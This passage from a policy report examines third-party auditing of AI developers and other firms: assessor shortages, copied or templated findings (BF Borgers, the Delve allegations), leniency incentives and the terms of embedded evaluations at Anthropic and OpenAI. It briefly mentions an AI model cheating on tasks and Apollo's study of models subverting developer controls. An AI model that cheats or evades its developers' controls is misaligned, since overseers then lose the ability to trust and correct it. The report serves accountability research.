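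### The case for letting newcomers in

Newcomers can bring methods that established firms don't use. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users, run them on a platform and record what its algorithm shows them. This test could check, without relying on the platform's own reports, whether it shows profiled adverts to children. Academic researchers developed much of this approach, and accounting firms would probably adopt it faster if they had to compete with people who already knew how to use it.

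More assessors would also make regulators and clients less dependent on a few firms. When three firms do 17 of 19 audits and follow the same industry advice, they can all leave the same gap in their audits. FTI, the only auditor to fault how a platform managed its risks to society, was not one of the three. But more choice makes it easier for a client to replace a strict auditor, as X did.

The simplest argument for newcomers is that they add capacity. In the earlier example, 120 companies needed a certificate within 8 weeks and the existing assessors had time for 60. Hiring 75 recruits raised the total to 84, with recruits assessing 30 of them. The example assumed that recruits were as good as experienced assessors. Suppose instead that 30% of companies have a serious problem, that experienced assessors find 80% of these problems and recruits find 50%, and that everyone reports what they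 find.

| | Experienced assessors only | With recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Companies assessed | 60 | 84 |
| Serious problems found | 14 | 17 |
| Serious problems missed at assessed companies | 4 | 8 |
| Share of clean reports that are wrong | 8% | 12% |

Recruits increase the number of problems found, even after allowing for the time experienced staff spend teaching them. With these numbers, this holds as long as recruits find more than about 16% of the serious problems at the companies they assess. But they make a clean report less reliable.

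Which effect matters more depends on what happens to companies that aren't assessed in time. If they keep selling their products, as AI developers mostly can today, a mediocre assessment is better than none, as long as customers don't trust it too much. If the law keeps a product off the market until it has a certificate, a queue delays safe and unsafe products alike, while the recruits' mistakes let about four more unsafe ones onto the market. Regulators therefore have more reason to be strict about who may do assessments if products can't be sold without a certificate.

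## Reports written from templates

Newcomers and overbooked experts can both save time by starting from the last report they wrote. Most assessors do this to some extent. It does no harm if they reuse only the headings and standard explanations, but it causes problems when they keep the findings too.

### A standard format and a copied finding

A standard format sets what an assessor examines and how they report it, so readers can compare companies and notice when something is missing. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose one for AI, with interview questions for each group of people involved with a system, a table of good practices to score the system against, and a report template. They argue that one-off assessments may find similar problems but don't let readers compare systems. They tried the format on a company's document-tagging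 tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each. But because the designers ran these trials themselves, the results are weak evidence of how a hurried commercial assessor would use the format.

A finding copied from a template doesn't depend on the evidence. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a developer closes the accounts of staff who leave. The assessor can put "we checked whether the company closes leavers' accounts" in every report. It can write "we checked 25 of the 310 people who left between March and August, and two could still open the model's weights" only after checking the accounts. A copied finding would be "the company promptly removes access; no exceptions noted". If the assessor could have written a sentence before meeting the client, that sentence can describe the method but shouldn't report a result.

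### How an assessor gets from one to the other

Nobody has observed an AI assessor doing this during a rush, but it probably happens in small steps that each seem reasonable at the time.

An assessor with enough time reuses the headings from an earlier report but plans the tests around the new client's risks. When there isn't time to plan new tests, the assessor reuses the earlier test plan as well. If the new client's AI agent can spend money and the earlier client's couldn't, the assessor then doesn't test how the agent spends it.

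Then the assessor fills in the expected results. Most companies pass most checks, so it is quicker to start with "no exceptions noted" everywhere and change the few that fail. This step does the most damage because a test that nobody ran counts as a pass instead of leaving a visible gap in the draft.

Suppose there are 60 checks, the client would fail 3 of them, and the assessor has time for only 40, which include 2 of the failures. A draft that starts blank ends up with 38 passes, 2 failures and 20 gaps that somebody has to explain. One that starts with every check marked as a pass ends up with 58 passes and 2 failures. It looks complete, and even thorough because it reports 2 failures. A colleague reviewing it would have to ask for the evidence behind each pass to discover that 20 of them have none.

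Templates also spread mistakes. Suppose 30 of 300 companies share a flaw, and each writer of a test plan has a one-in-ten chance of forgetting to check for it. If ten assessors write their own plans and take 30 clients each, on average one forgets and misses about 3 flaws. If all ten use the same template, there is a one-in-ten chance that they miss all 30. The average number missed is 3 in both cases, but with separate plans, some assessors will almost certainly find the flaw and can warn the rest. If the shared template omits the check, nobody finds the flaw, so nobody has a reason to look for it.

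One advantage of a shared template is that correcting it once improves every later report. This is a reason to make templates public, since outsiders can then point out what is missing.

### Copied working papers at BF Borgers

The best-established case of copying comes from financial auditing. The SEC (2024) found that staff at BF Borgers, a US audit firm, copied working papers from earlier engagements, changed only the dates, and passed them off as evidence for the current period. The papers described planning meetings and reviews that never happened. The firm's work appeared in the filings of 369 clients between January 2021 and June 2023, and at least 75% of those filings relied on audits or reviews that broke professional standards. CFO Dive puts the number of affected filings at 1,625 or more, about 54 a month. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million. Both accepted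 permanent bans from practising before the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings.

The staff seem to have copied mainly from the same client's earlier papers rather than from other clients' papers. The old papers would therefore have suited the client fairly well, but copying them would have hidden whatever had changed since. Investors had little chance of noticing, because they don't see working papers and honest auditors also use standard wording in their published opinions.

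The SEC called BF Borgers's failures deliberate and said that staff copied the papers on the owner's instructions. It didn't blame a deadline. Public companies file every quarter, so BF Borgers always had a deadline ahead, but so did its competitors. The most likely motive was to save money, since copying costs much less than auditing.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a US start-up whose software helps companies obtain security reports such as SOC 2. In March 2026 an anonymous writer whose employer had been a client accused Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and getting audit firms to sign them. In *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) analysed 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, mostly or entirely drafts. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them, and another sentence, with the same grammatical mistake each time, appeared in 492. Some drafts contained the auditor's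 verdict before the client had described its own systems.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies this. The company said it supplies drafts for customers to edit, and that independent licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final reports. It also said that the templates came from auditors and that overlap is normal because many clients adopt the same set of controls.

That could explain why the descriptions of controls match, but it doesn't explain matching results well. In the leak, 259 reports covered tests over a period of time. According to deepdelver, all of them stated that the client had made no significant changes to key people or roles and that no customer had left. Even if 99% of companies had no such staff changes in a given period, the chance that all 259 had none would be 0.99^259, or about 7%. If 95% had none, the chance would be less than 2 in a million.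 The calculation assumes that the companies are independent, since staff changes at one start-up have little to do with those at another.

The calculation is strong evidence that somebody filled in these results beforehand, but it doesn't prove that the auditors left them unchanged. Settling that would require comparing the drafts with the final reports and examining the auditors' own test records. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

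Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, dropped the company, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later apologised to customers. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he wrote that the company "moved quickly to scale" and had fallen short of its own standard. Delve offered free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and stopped all automation that touched audits. Kaushik also said that the evidence came from a cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's service under false pretences, which may be true but doesn't explain why the results match.

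The clients mostly wanted a report so that they could close sales, and no legal deadline was involved. deepdelver describes a sales pitch that promised 10 hours' work instead of hundreds and, for clients who signed within 24 hours, cut the price from $15,000 to $6,000 with a second certificate and a penetration test (a simulated attack) included. If the account is right, the copying came from low prices and the clients' impatience. deepdelver's own company contributed by adopting security policies that it knew were inaccurate but had no time to rewrite.

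Accountants had raised similar worries about the wider market a month earlier. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), Terry O'Brien of the assurance firm Schellman described finding reports that were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with the cheap providers. But in the same journal's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026), Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the US accountants' institute, also described software vendors allegedly drafting boilerplate reports for accountants who had done no work on them. She added that most companies hire credible firms and most firms use the software properly.

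### A bias audit that is mostly arithmetic

New York City's Local Law 144 led to uniform reports in a different way. Since 5 July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs in the city have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of it.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get its impact ratio. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. An auditor may examine other features of the tool, but as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the rules don't require it.

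An auditor can therefore comply without checking whether the tool predicts who will do the job well or treats older or disabled applicants fairly. The minimum is narrow enough for software to calculate. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes a program that the authors' company built to do this.

These audits do not count as templated reports here if the auditor calculates the ratios from each client's own data. Copying a choice from one audit to the next can still hide a problem. For example, auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, on the grounds that small groups give unreliable figures. That makes sense with 500 applicants, because 2% is only 10 people. But with 100,000 applicants, the same cutoff also excludes a group of 1,900, whose selection rate would be quite precise.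 An auditor who always applies the exclusion discards good evidence about the groups that may most need it.

Few employers published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, because they can't tell which ones use a tool it covers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, could identify only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit.

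*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and from the companies that make the tools, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

The city did little to catch weak audits. In December 2025 the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026) reports that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the city's reviews of the bias audits themselves were inadequate, and that the city agreed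 to most of the recommended changes. The last two sources come from firms that sell bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

So few audits have been published that there is no sign of a rush to meet the law's start date. The law's narrow wording better explains the thin reports. An auditor who does more than the minimum has to charge more for work the client doesn't need. Langley also reports that three firms wrote more than half of the audits, so a poor choice in one firm's method could affect a large share of them.

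### What a reader can check

The AICPA responded to the SOC 2 problem with advice for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) says reviewing one engagement is often not enough. If a firm's timelines seem unreasonable, reviewers should pick several engagements led by different partners, often about five, and compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures can mean the work fails professional standards.

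Ordinary readers can look for many of the same signs.

| Part of the report | Normal across many clients | Suggests copying |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The same kinds of records | No named systems, numbers of records or people interviewed |
| Tests | The same method for the same control | The same tests and sample sizes whatever the client's risks |
| Results | Many passes | The same exceptions, or the same typing errors, for every client |
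| Exclusions | Standard legal limits | No mention of anything the assessor couldn't see or test |
| Dates | Tests spread over the engagement | A conclusion that predates the client's evidence |

Detailed evidence is a better sign than dates, which are easy to fake, as BF Borgers' staff showed. It is harder to invent, and the client's own staff can more easily recognise when it is wrong. METR, for instance, could get its figures on cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only by reading that model's runs.

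A report with no failed tests may well be honest. If companies typically fail 2% of checks and a report covers 100 of them, about 13% of honest reports will have no failures, since 0.98^100 is about 0.13. Many clients also fix their faults before the assessor arrives, which makes clean reports more common. Five clean reports in a row from the same assessor are more suspicious, because the chance of that at a 2% failure rate is about 1 in 24,000.

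A customer who has only one supplier's report can check whether the tests in it suit that supplier's risks. A cloud company and a payroll company face different risks, so their auditors should test different things. The customer can also look at how the auditor did each test. In a hurried report, the auditor may have asked the supplier's staff whether a control works but not checked any records.

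Readers need several reports to find shared text, but SOC 2 reports are confidential. deepdelver could compare hundreds only because someone leaked them. Large companies that collect reports from many suppliers could search them for repeated sentences in an afternoon. Frontier AI developers have so few assessors, and publish so few full reports, that readers may have only two or three from each assessor to compare.

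### Whether automation eases the rush

Automated testing can make an assessment better as well as faster. Suppose a client has 500 staff accounts and 10 of them have access they shouldn't. An assessor who checks 25 accounts by hand has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 10. A program can check all 500 and find every one, if the client connects the right systems and the program has the right rules. Automated testing also replaces screenshots, which are slow for clients to gather and fairly easy to fake.

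The time saved may still be modest. In the earlier example, the assessors had time for only 60 of the 120 companies, at 400 hours each. If software saves 60 hours per job on collecting records and drafting, they can serve 70 companies. They could serve all 120 only if software did half the work without loss of depth. That is more plausible for a certificate based on access records than for a test of an AI agent, where assessors spend much of their time working out why something odd happened.

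The AICPA supports using these tools but warns accountants about depending on the vendors. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) advises members to look closely at any contract that shifts control, professional judgement or access to evidence to the vendor. A vendor that promises clients a report within days has in effect set the auditor's deadline, and the auditor may not be able to extend it without losing the vendor's referrals.

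A language model can speed up drafting and turn real test records into clear prose. But it can also produce a convincing finding when there are no records, and word that finding differently for each client. The search that found the same sentence in 493 Delve drafts would then find nothing, even if the conclusions were all identical.

Assessors could deal with this by linking each finding to the record behind it, such as a log entry or a numbered test run, so that a reviewer can check a few of them. This would work however the assessor drafted the text. Software can create most of the links, but someone still has to open the records and decide whether they support the findings, and assessors in a rush will be tempted to skip that too.

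## Why assessors may go easy on their clients

Short tests, inexperience and copied findings mostly stop assessors from finding problems. But an assessor can also find a serious problem and play it down, usually without having to lie. The assessor can describe a failed safeguard as an area for improvement, or accept the client's promise to fix it and write a clean conclusion.

### When leniency pays

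An assessor gains from leniency when

value of the future business that an honest report would lose > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

The left side depends on how much more likely the client is to leave after an honest report, and on how hard that client is to replace. Exposure means someone later shows that the assessor let a serious problem through, perhaps after an accident, a leak or an inspection. The assessor may then lose other clients or its accreditation, or lose a lawsuit.

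Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client is worth $300,000 in future profit to an assessor. A replacement is worth only $100,000 because finding one takes months, so losing the client costs the assessor $200,000. If an honest report makes the client 50 percentage points more likely to leave, honesty costs $100,000 on average. If leniency has a 4% chance of being exposed and exposure would cost $3 million, leniency costs $120,000 on average, so the assessor is better off being honest, but only by $20,000.

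During a rush, an assessor can replace a lost client more easily because other companies are already waiting. The replacement might be worth $250,000, in which case honesty would cost the assessor only $25,000 on average. If nothing else changed, a shortage of assessors would make them more honest, because they could afford to lose clients who objected.

But a client that needs a pass by a certain date is also more likely to leave if the assessor won't promise one. Suppose refusing now adds 90 percentage points to the chance of losing the client, up from 50. An inspector who can review 10 reports a year also covers a smaller share of them as their number grows, from a third of 30 to a twelfth of 120. If the chance of exposure falls in the same proportion, from 4% to 1%, leniency costs the assessor only $30,000 on average.

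| Situation | Average cost of honesty | Average cost of leniency | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 50% × $200,000 = $100,000 | 4% × $3 million = $120,000 | Honesty |
| Rush, if only replacement gets easier | 50% × $50,000 = $25,000 | 4% × $3 million = $120,000 | Honesty |
| Rush, if clients also leave more readily and checks get thinner | 90% × $50,000 = $45,000 | 1% × $3 million = $30,000 | Leniency |

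Nobody has measured these amounts for AI assessors, so the model can't predict whether a particular rush will make them more or less lenient. Few assessors would make the calculation anyway, and many would report a dangerous fault whatever the consequences for themselves. The pressure is more likely to affect smaller decisions, such as how strongly to word a finding.

The fee for the current job also matters. In a rush, an assessor might earn several years' income in a few months, and it could lose much of that by refusing to promise passes. An assessor exposed for lax work loses mainly future business, and there will be less of that to lose after the deadline. A firm that opened to serve a single deadline may close before anyone discovers what it missed. The danger is smaller when the same clients need an assessment every year, as developers in Illinois will from 2028.

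On this model, assessors could be most tempted to go easy on clients just after a rush. Firms that hired staff for the deadline then have to keep them busy when clients are scarce. If certificates last three years, as they do under CMMC, most clients won't need another for some time, so an assessor that loses a client may not find a replacement.

Clients can also get lenient reports from honest assessors by sounding out several before hiring one. Suppose a product has a borderline fault, and each assessor independently has a 20% chance of judging it acceptable. If the client sounds out three assessors instead of one, the chance that at least one would pass the product rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Having someone else pick the assessor would prevent this. A shortage of assessors would partly prevent it too, because fully booked assessors don't have to compete for clients, but newcomers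 looking for work would let clients choose again.

Strict auditors sometimes lose clients. FTI Consulting lost X after the first round of EU platform audits, though X may have had reasons other than FTI's strictness. FTI doesn't seem to have become more lenient since, judging by its audits of Pornhub. An established consulting firm can probably absorb the loss of one audit client much better than an assessor with only four or five.

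### Access instead of fees

Assessors can get access to a frontier developer's private models only from that developer. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that companies give this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thought short testing windows and limited access were "downstream of this problem". An accountant who loses one bank as a client can do much the same work for another, but an assessor that loses its access to OpenAI can't study OpenAI's unreleased models at another company.

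If there were no replacement client in the example above, losing the client would cost the assessor the full $300,000. Honesty would then cost $150,000 on average, compared with $120,000 for leniency, so leniency would be cheaper even in an ordinary year.

Refusing payment doesn't remove the pressure to go easy on a client. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Even METR depends operationally on developers, because it can't examine an unreleased model without their cooperation. The same is true of any outside assessor without a legal right to access the model.

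Developers need assessors too, especially in the last weeks before the White House accord's hiring date, when a public refusal from a well-known assessor would be awkward. An assessor therefore has its best chance of getting good access and publication rights before it signs. Once the developer has met its commitment, the assessor's main remaining threat is to quit publicly. Even before signing, though, a developer that dislikes one assessor's terms can try another, because the accord doesn't define who qualifies. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with several other organisations.

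### METR's account of its own compromises

METR was unusually frank about this dependence in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers the internal use of AI at four developers. It wrote that its need for strong working relationships with companies had affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way.

Companies could leave the project silently, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and mentioned them in the report only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some supporting details were removed without a note. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, but customers and regulators can't put pressure on the worst developer if they don't know which one it is.

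In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful assessor would drop many such claims anyway. It would be a problem if METR applied a looser test to flattering claims, because a report that drops weak criticism but keeps weak praise makes the client look better than the evidence supports, even if every sentence is true. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it hid a serious problem, but it said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

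METR has since worked under two other sets of terms at Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of one part of an internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The other terms came with much deeper access. In October 2026, six METR evaluators started work inside Anthropic, which had given up any veto over their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed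 to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The review done under terms that gave Anthropic more control therefore reached readers unredacted, while the other was heavily redacted. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single document, in what they called a relatively lightweight review. An assessor with deeper access sees more that the client wants to keep private.

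Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate reason, but the assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, so much of the evidence for its conclusions was bound to be commercially sensitive. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently if they had seen it.

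### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. He considers that plausible but says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

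The four have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that hoped to be bought by its client would have a strong reason to please that client, even if it charged no fee. By this account, though, Goodfire preferred to stay independent.

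Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes the terms of its work at OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks there from early December, with access to a handful of models and to selected safety tests and records. They take no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

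OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can therefore act on problems that the public never hears about, but customers would have no way of knowing whether it did.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. The six weeks end in mid-January, so Transluce may well be writing its report on the pilot while OpenAI decides how much access to allow for the fuller one. That would give OpenAI the same kind of leverage over Transluce that a paying client has over an assessor through future fees.

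Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

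Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitoring system for a week. If Apollo can't see the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks, and a formal confirmation is better evidence than a chat. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep an awkward fact out of the report by declining to confirm it, if Apollo can't establish it independently.

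| Engagement | Developer's control over publication | What the assessor could say about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four developers, early 2026 | Could redact its own non-public information or leave silently, but not approve the public report | Which redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Could redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
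| Transluce at OpenAI | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI refused and how restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently | How redactions and refusals to confirm affected its conclusions |

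### The dispute over access

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's agreements offered much less than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the four assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might have learned what staff were worried about.

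Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would probably discourage an employee who wanted to raise a problem quietly.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, so he knew how such work is done, though he may also have had a grievance.

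By 4 December Apollo was complaining too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent it from reaching a definitive result.

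Apollo publicly criticised its client, OpenAI, during the pilot. This is evidence against the simplest worry about access, that an assessor who depends on a client for it will keep quiet. However, Apollo's agreement explicitly allows it to explain the limits of its work, and OpenAI had little to gain by punishing it while the press was covering the dispute. Reporting a dangerous fault just before a launch would be a harder test, because the finding could harm the client far more than bad press.

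### Whether embedded evaluators would do better

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason to test earlier. How dangerous a model is depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't judge from the model's answers. Assessors who work inside the company can examine these directly, sometimes over several months.

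Embedding assessors with a developer should make them more likely to find a problem but may make them less likely to report it. Suppose that outsiders who test a model just before release find 40% of serious problems and report 90% of those, so that 36% of all serious problems are reported. If an embedded team finds 80%, it needs to report only 45% of those to do equally well. Embedding could therefore be worthwhile even if it makes assessors much less candid. However, readers may trust an embedded team's clean reports more than they should, because they know how much the team was able to see.

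Assessors may be less candid about clients they have befriended. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk at the company start going to staff drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither gave an example in which this effect was measured, but auditors need to talk to staff, as Chiodo insists, and it is hard to do that for months without getting to know them.

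Some assessors have ties to AI companies before they start an assessment. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 staff, and that $10 million of its recent funding came from a RAND Corporation programme. That programme received money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

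The funding link is indirect, and Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR. The social ties are better documented because METR disclosed them itself. It would be a mistake to judge assessors only by what they disclose, since one that kept quiet about its social ties would have given its critics less to quote.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties have not silenced METR. NPR reports that the assessment raised concerns about how close leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful models autonomously, and some people in the field called for new regulation. But Anthropic may not have minded the conclusion much. Its chief executive had argued in September that the industry should slow down, and evidence that AI was speeding up research supported his case. A report that contradicted something Anthropic wanted people to believe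 would be stronger evidence of METR's independence.

Redaction is harder for outsiders to judge. Amodei's proposal let Anthropic remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Edwards told Krywko that redaction would still be a political and commercial question. A sentence can be both unfavourable and proprietary. For example, if an assessor found that a safeguard failed because of an unusual training method, the company could properly redact the method and leave readers with a claim they couldn't check.

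The timing of publication also gives the client some control. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixes before publishing their findings. This keeps attackers from learning about a fault they can still exploit. Near a release deadline, it could also mean that customers read about the fault only after they have started using the model, unless the developer delays the launch until it has fixed the problem.

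Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors make friends at work too, but Gyges points out that the law requires banks to accept supervision, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

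## Postponing deadlines, staggering them or narrowing the work

A regulator that can't produce more assessors can still change the date or ask for less work. In July 2026 the EU did both.

### Why the EU moved its dates

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay. Member states were late in appointing the authorities that enforce the Act and the bodies that assess products under it. There were also no harmonised standards, the technical documents a company can follow to show that it meets EU law. Without them, assessors have to decide for themselves what the law's general wording requires, as the auditors of online platforms did.

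The Commission wanted the rules to start once standards or other guidance were ready, or by a set date at the latest. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final law has fixed dates instead. Tying the start date to the standards ensures that the rules don't apply before the standards are ready, but assessors don't know when to hire, and companies that want a delay have a reason to slow work on the standards. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but the standards may not be ready by then.

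The new law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original August deadline. Companies that had prepared for that deadline had already paid for work that slower competitors could put off for another 16 months.

The law also gives notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices 18 months in which they can, under certain conditions, assess the AI in those products. That permission ends in late January 2028, about six months before the rules apply to those products. A notified body that hasn't been designated under the AI Act by then would have to stop assessing the AI just as manufacturers are hurrying to meet the deadline.

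Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that even an August 2028 deadline may be too soon. It expects designation under the AI Act to start in early 2027 at best. That leaves less than two years to designate the notified bodies and then assess the products, and Team-NB predicts bottlenecks near the deadline.

Past experience supports the warning. Designation under the EU's medical device rules took 842 days on average, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). At that pace, a body that applied in February 2027 would be ready in May 2029. Designation may go faster this time, because a body can submit a single application covering both AI and the products that contain it. Team-NB also has an interest in the matter. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that it wants the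 EU to rely on existing frameworks for appointing notified bodies, which would save its members work.

### What happened with medical devices

The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) in 2017, after scandals such as the one over breast implants that a French company had filled with industrial silicone. The MDR required manufacturers to get new certificates for devices already on sale, which had been certified under older, weaker laws. A parallel law, the IVDR, did the same for products such as blood tests. The EU has since postponed the deadlines under these laws four times.

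| Year | What moved |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Start of the MDR, from May 2020 to May 2021, because of the pandemic |
| 2022 | End of the IVDR's transition, to between 2025 and 2028 |
| 2023 | End of the MDR's transition, from May 2024 to December 2027 for higher-risk devices and December 2028 for others |
| 2024 | End of the IVDR's transition again, to between December 2027 and December 2029 |

The next table shows how quickly capacity grew under the MDR. The numbers of notified bodies come from Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), and the running totals of applications and certificates from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026).

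| Year | Notified bodies | Applications by autumn | Certificates by autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 3,920 | 502 |
| 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| 2023 | 42 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| 2024 | 50 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| 2025 | 52 | 33,107 | 17,507 |

The gap between the last two columns overstates the queue, because the total includes refused applications and requests to change existing certificates. But there was a clear shortage in January 2023, when more than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. At their current pace, notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then.

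Manufacturers kept the extra time granted by the 2023 extension only if they applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and signed a contract with one by 26 September 2024. Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the biggest rise between any two of the institute's surveys, and by only 2,050 in the following four months. Many manufacturers had evidently waited for the interim deadline, but it led them to apply more than three years before the final one.

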